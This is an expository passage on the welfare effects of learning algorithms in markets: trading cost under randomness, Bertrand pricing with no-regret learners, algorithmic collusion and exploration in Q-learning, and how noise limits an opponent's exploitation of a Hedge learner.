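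Two traders who independently picked one of the 20 orders at random would also produce a bend in the curve, so the slower rise above κ = 2 does not require correlation between the traders' orders.

### What randomness does to the cost

If Dₜ is random, its expected square is the square of its mean plus its variance. The formula then becomes

expected social cost = (1 − κ/2) Σₜ (mean of Dₜ)² + (1 − κ/2) Σₜ (variance of Dₜ) + 200κ.

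When average trades are held fixed, day-to-day randomness raises the cost if κ is below 2 and lowers it if κ is above 2. The next table compares three ways of trading in which each trader buys an average of two shares a day. In the second and third, the traders draw one of the 20 block schedules at random, either independently or together.

| κ | Two shares a day each | Independent random schedules | Same random schedule |
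|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 240 | 400 |
| 1 | 240 | 320 | 400 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 560 | 480 | 400 |
| 5 | 880 | 640 | 400 |

Correlation lowers the cost above κ = 2 if it makes the traders buy on the same days as each other and sell on the same days, since that raises the variance of Dₜ. It raises the cost if they take opposite sides. Kearns and Shi's correlation measure cannot distinguish these cases, because it shows only that the choices are not independent.

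The experiment does not show how the noise level affects welfare, because the perturbation size was the same in every run. The effect cannot be determined from the formula either, because a larger perturbation would change both the traders' average schedules and the variation around them, and these two changes could have opposite effects on cost. Repeating the simulation on each side of κ = 2, with perturbation sizes from 50 to about 1,600, would test the effect directly.

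Hossain, Shi and colleagues (2026) cover only part of this range in a follow-up paper, *Learning to Strategically Acquire Resources in Competition*. They let traders buy fractional amounts and have private information about the market. They prove that the game always has a unique equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, and give conditions under which learners converge to it. In their model, a day's purchases affect that day's price through both the temporary and the lasting impact. Rewriting their price in the form used above gives a κ between 0 and 1. With fixed targets and no outside traders, randomness around given average trades can then only raise the social cost.

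### Sellers who undercut each other

In Bertrand competition, sellers of identical goods set prices at the same time, and the seller with the lowest price serves every customer, or shares them equally with any sellers who tie. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others, so the equilibrium price is close to cost. Prices in real markets are often higher, and *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asks whether learning could explain these higher prices.

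Their answer depends on the kind of regret. If demand does not rise with price, two sellers with the same cost have a CCE in which each makes at least 1/(4e²), or about 3%, of a monopolist's profit. In their calculations for four standard demand functions, the best CCE gives each seller about 1/e, or 37%. So some pair of algorithms with no ordinary regret (which they call external regret) can sustain high prices. But if neither seller has swap regret, each one's profit is at most one price step times the demand at the lowest price above cost. With 100 price steps and one unit of demand, this limit is 0.01.

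The gap arises for the same reason as in the first-price auctions described earlier, with high prices in place of low bids. If one customer will pay up to 1 and production is free, two sellers who always post the same price, drawn at random from a suitable distribution, can each earn 1/e without regret. A seller with no swap regret would replace each high price with a slightly lower one.

Prices can stay high even when one seller has no swap regret. Maiti and colleagues construct an example in which such a seller and one with only an ordinary no-regret guarantee both earn a constant fraction of the monopoly profit. With three or more sellers, two with no swap regret are enough to bring prices down, whatever the others do within the equilibrium. High prices also become harder to sustain as the number of sellers grows, even when sellers have only the ordinary guarantee. In the calculations,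 profits are negligible with more than five sellers.

Maiti and colleagues warn that these statements about what some no-regret algorithms can do don't apply to every such algorithm. Hedge, a multiplicative-weights algorithm, appears to be an exception. According to *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), earlier work proved that a class of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights converges to Nash equilibrium in repeated price competition.

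Ordinary learners can also disrupt a cartel. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) considers N sellers who keep prices high by threatening to punish anyone who undercuts. The paper proves that if one seller with at most the median profit switches to a no-regret algorithm, the average market price falls to at most (1 + ln N)/N of the highest possible price, apart from small errors.

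A seller who was earning 1/N cannot raise this profit appreciably by switching, because the original strategies were an equilibrium. Since the seller has no regret, always charging a price p would also have earned at most 1/N, so the others' lowest price can exceed p at most a fraction 1/(Np) of the time. Adding up over all p limits the average price to (1 + ln N)/N, which is 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.06 for a hundred. If M sellers switch, the limit is M/e^(M−1), or 0.09 for five, regardless of what the remaining sellers do. A single switch may not limit the average price this way if the other sellers can detect who switched and adapt their strategies.

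### Total surplus and who receives it

Economists usually measure a market's welfare by total surplus, which is the sellers' profits plus the customers' gains. In the example with one customer who will pay up to 1, total surplus is 1 at any price the customer accepts, so two sellers who collude to raise the price harm the customer without reducing total surplus.

If demand at price p is 1 − p and production is free, total surplus is (1 − p²)/2, so a price of p loses a fraction p² of the maximum. A monopolist charges 1/2, which loses 25%. If two sellers reach the CCE in which their prices always match and each earns 1/e of the monopoly profit, the average loss is about 12%. Customers then keep about 51% of the maximum surplus, compared with all of it when the price equals cost.

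Total surplus can change much less than customer surplus. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) studies sellers that use language models to set prices. In its market for identical goods, total surplus is 260 per period at every price. In its other market, the goods are differentiated and some customers may not buy at all. Customer surplus there was 33.7 per period under one agent setup and 66.1 under another, compared with 71.5 at the Nash equilibrium. The paper's formulas imply that, if two sellers charge the same price, the fall from 71.5 to 33.7 cuts customer surplus by about half but total surplus by only about 13%.

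Maiti and colleagues' experiment with learning rates also mainly concerns how welfare is divided. Two sellers face fixed demand and use a version of Hedge with no swap regret for ten million rounds. The first seller has no costs, while the second has a unit cost of 1, equal to the highest price customers will pay. With equal learning rates, the most common market price is about 0.8. It falls to about 0.7 when the first seller learns faster and rises to about 0.9 when the second does. They suggest that a faster first seller undercuts sooner, while a faster second seller sooner abandons prices at which it loses money.

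Total surplus is 1 in every round the first seller wins, whether the price is 0.7 or 0.9. It is lower only when the second seller makes a sale, because that sale wastes the second seller's production cost. When that cost is 0.5, the price stays near 0.5 at all the learning rates tested.

### Exploration in pricing algorithms

Many pricing simulations use Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration, in which a seller picks a random price with probability ε and otherwise the price with the highest estimated value. This ε is a noise level, not the error of an ε-CCE. Some studies let ε shrink to zero and measure prices at the end, while others keep it constant.

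*The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025) measures total surplus directly. Two firms choose how much to produce, and the market price is 91 minus total output. When both have a unit cost of 19, they produce about 40 units together, compared with 48 at the Nash equilibrium and 36 under a monopoly. An output of 40 gives a total surplus of 2,080, about 80% of the maximum, while the Nash equilibrium gives 89% and a monopoly 75%.

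Martin and colleagues got similar results when they slowed the decline of the exploration rate ε, so that each estimate received about 100 random updates on average instead of 21, and when they separately raised the learning rate from 0.15 to 0.2. Removing the firms' memory of the previous round had a much larger effect and brought output close to the Nash level. Exploration had almost disappeared by the time they measured output, so these tests show the effect of noise during learning but not of permanent noise.

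The firms have not reached an approximate CCE with a small error. If each produces 20 units, its profit is 640, but always producing 26 against the same rival output would earn 676. Each firm therefore has a regret of about 36 per round, or nearly 6% of its profit. A firm that remembers the last round can avoid this deviation because its rival might retaliate, but the regret calculation leaves out retaliation because it holds the rival's output fixed.

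Constant exploration generally leads to lower prices. In simulations with 100 possible prices, *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) finds that learners with a constant exploration rate ε tend towards Nash prices, while those with a declining ε usually reach higher prices. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learners do not collude in Bertrand markets if ε is large enough. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also simulates declining exploration and finds that high prices appear late and abruptly, probably once ε has become small.

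This pattern suggests that steady exploration should raise total surplus wherever lower prices raise it. The random prices reduce surplus only slightly when goods are identical, because customers buy from the cheaper seller. Suppose demand is 1 − p, production is free and two sellers charge almost nothing except when they explore. Customers then face a high price only if both sellers explore at once. With ε = 0.1 and uniformly random prices, the average loss is 0.17% of total surplus, compared with 25% under a monopoly.

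But prices can take an extremely long time to fall. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, study Q-learners without memory in a class of games that includes Bertrand competition. They prove that with a constant but very small exploration rate ε, the learners almost always play the Nash equilibrium in the long run. The time this takes grows faster than exponentially with the discount factor, which measures how much the sellers value future profits.

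Exploration is responsible for both the convergence and the delay. A random price just below the rival's can start a round of undercutting that moves the sellers towards equilibrium. A random price that is far too low has the opposite effect, because of how Q-learning values it. The algorithm moves the price's estimate towards

current profit + (discount factor) × (highest estimate for any price).

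Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a seller's usual price earns 0.5 per round, so the estimated value of that price is 5. If the seller tries a price that earns only 0.1, the target for that price is 0.1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6, although charging it forever would be worth 1. The seller may later adopt the low price, find that it earns too little and return to a high one. When Xu and Zhao stopped one of the two sellers from exploring unprofitable prices, play reached equilibrium in a reasonable time.

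When the discount factor is high, raising the learning rate first shortens the time to equilibrium, then lengthens it, and finally shortens it again. Noise from logit choice makes a collusive outcome harder to leave, because sellers rarely try prices with very low estimates. Xu and Zhao cite a proof that, under some conditions, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can survive in the long run with logit choice.

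These results mean that it matters when welfare is measured. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) argues that welfare losses depend on whether collusion survives continued exploration, not just on whether collusive strategies exist. Testing this requires a simulation in which the learners keep exploring.

### Noise against a strategic opponent

Noise can also change how payoffs are divided when only one player learns and the other anticipates the learner's behavior. In a constant-sum game, only this division can change. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) ask whether noise protects the learner in such games. They measure the opponent's surplus, its total payoff above what it could guarantee against a perfect player.

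The main example is a penalty kick. The kicker scores if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way, so each side can guarantee a success rate of 1/2. Suppose the goalkeeper uses Hedge with learning rate η and the kicker alternates between left and right. As in the earlier example with alternating costs, Hedge favours the side that has just done well, so over T kicks the kicker scores about ηT/8 more goals than the guaranteed T/2. With η = 0.043, that is about 54 extra goals in 10,000 kicks. This surplus can never exceed the goalkeeper's regret.

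The kicker can also exploit how a learner chooses among equally good actions. Suppose the goalkeeper has two ways of diving left and one of diving right. If the kicker aims left and right equally often, all three dives are equally good, and Hedge gives each a probability of 1/3. The goalkeeper then dives left two-thirds of the time, so the kicker gains by aiming right slightly more often, as long as the shift is too small to change the goalkeeper's behaviour much.

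Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis add noise to the learner's totals and let the learning rate fall in proportion to t^(−ρ), for ρ between 0 and 1. The noise is either fresh, with a similar size in every round, or accumulating, as small independent errors in each round's payoffs build up in the totals. The table shows how fast the opponent's surplus can grow under the conditions of their theorems.

| Noise in the learner's totals | Exploiting the choice among ties | Alternating |
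|---|---|---|
| None or fresh | at least T^ρ | at least T^(1−ρ) |
| Accumulating, ρ > 1/2 | at least T^ρ | at least T^(1−ρ) |
| Accumulating, ρ = 1/2 | at least √T | at least √T |
| Accumulating, ρ < 1/2 | at least T^ρ | √T in matching pennies |

Fresh noise does not slow the growth of the surplus, because a falling learning rate reduces the effects of both the noise and the payoffs. At the standard rate, ρ = 1/2, an informed opponent can gain in proportion to √T, the same order as without noise.

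Accumulating noise gives the goalkeeper some protection when the learning rate falls slowly. The errors grow as √t, so for ρ below 1/2 they eventually dominate the goalkeeper's choices, and one more kick to the left hardly changes the next dive. With ρ = 1/4 and 10,000 kicks, the kicker's gain from alternating is on the order of 100 goals instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

The protection also depends on how the errors are related. In the example with two left dives, the goalkeeper still dives left two-thirds of the time if the errors are independent and equal in size. If the errors for the two left dives are almost identical, the goalkeeper dives each way about half the time, and the kicker gains almost nothing by favouring one side.
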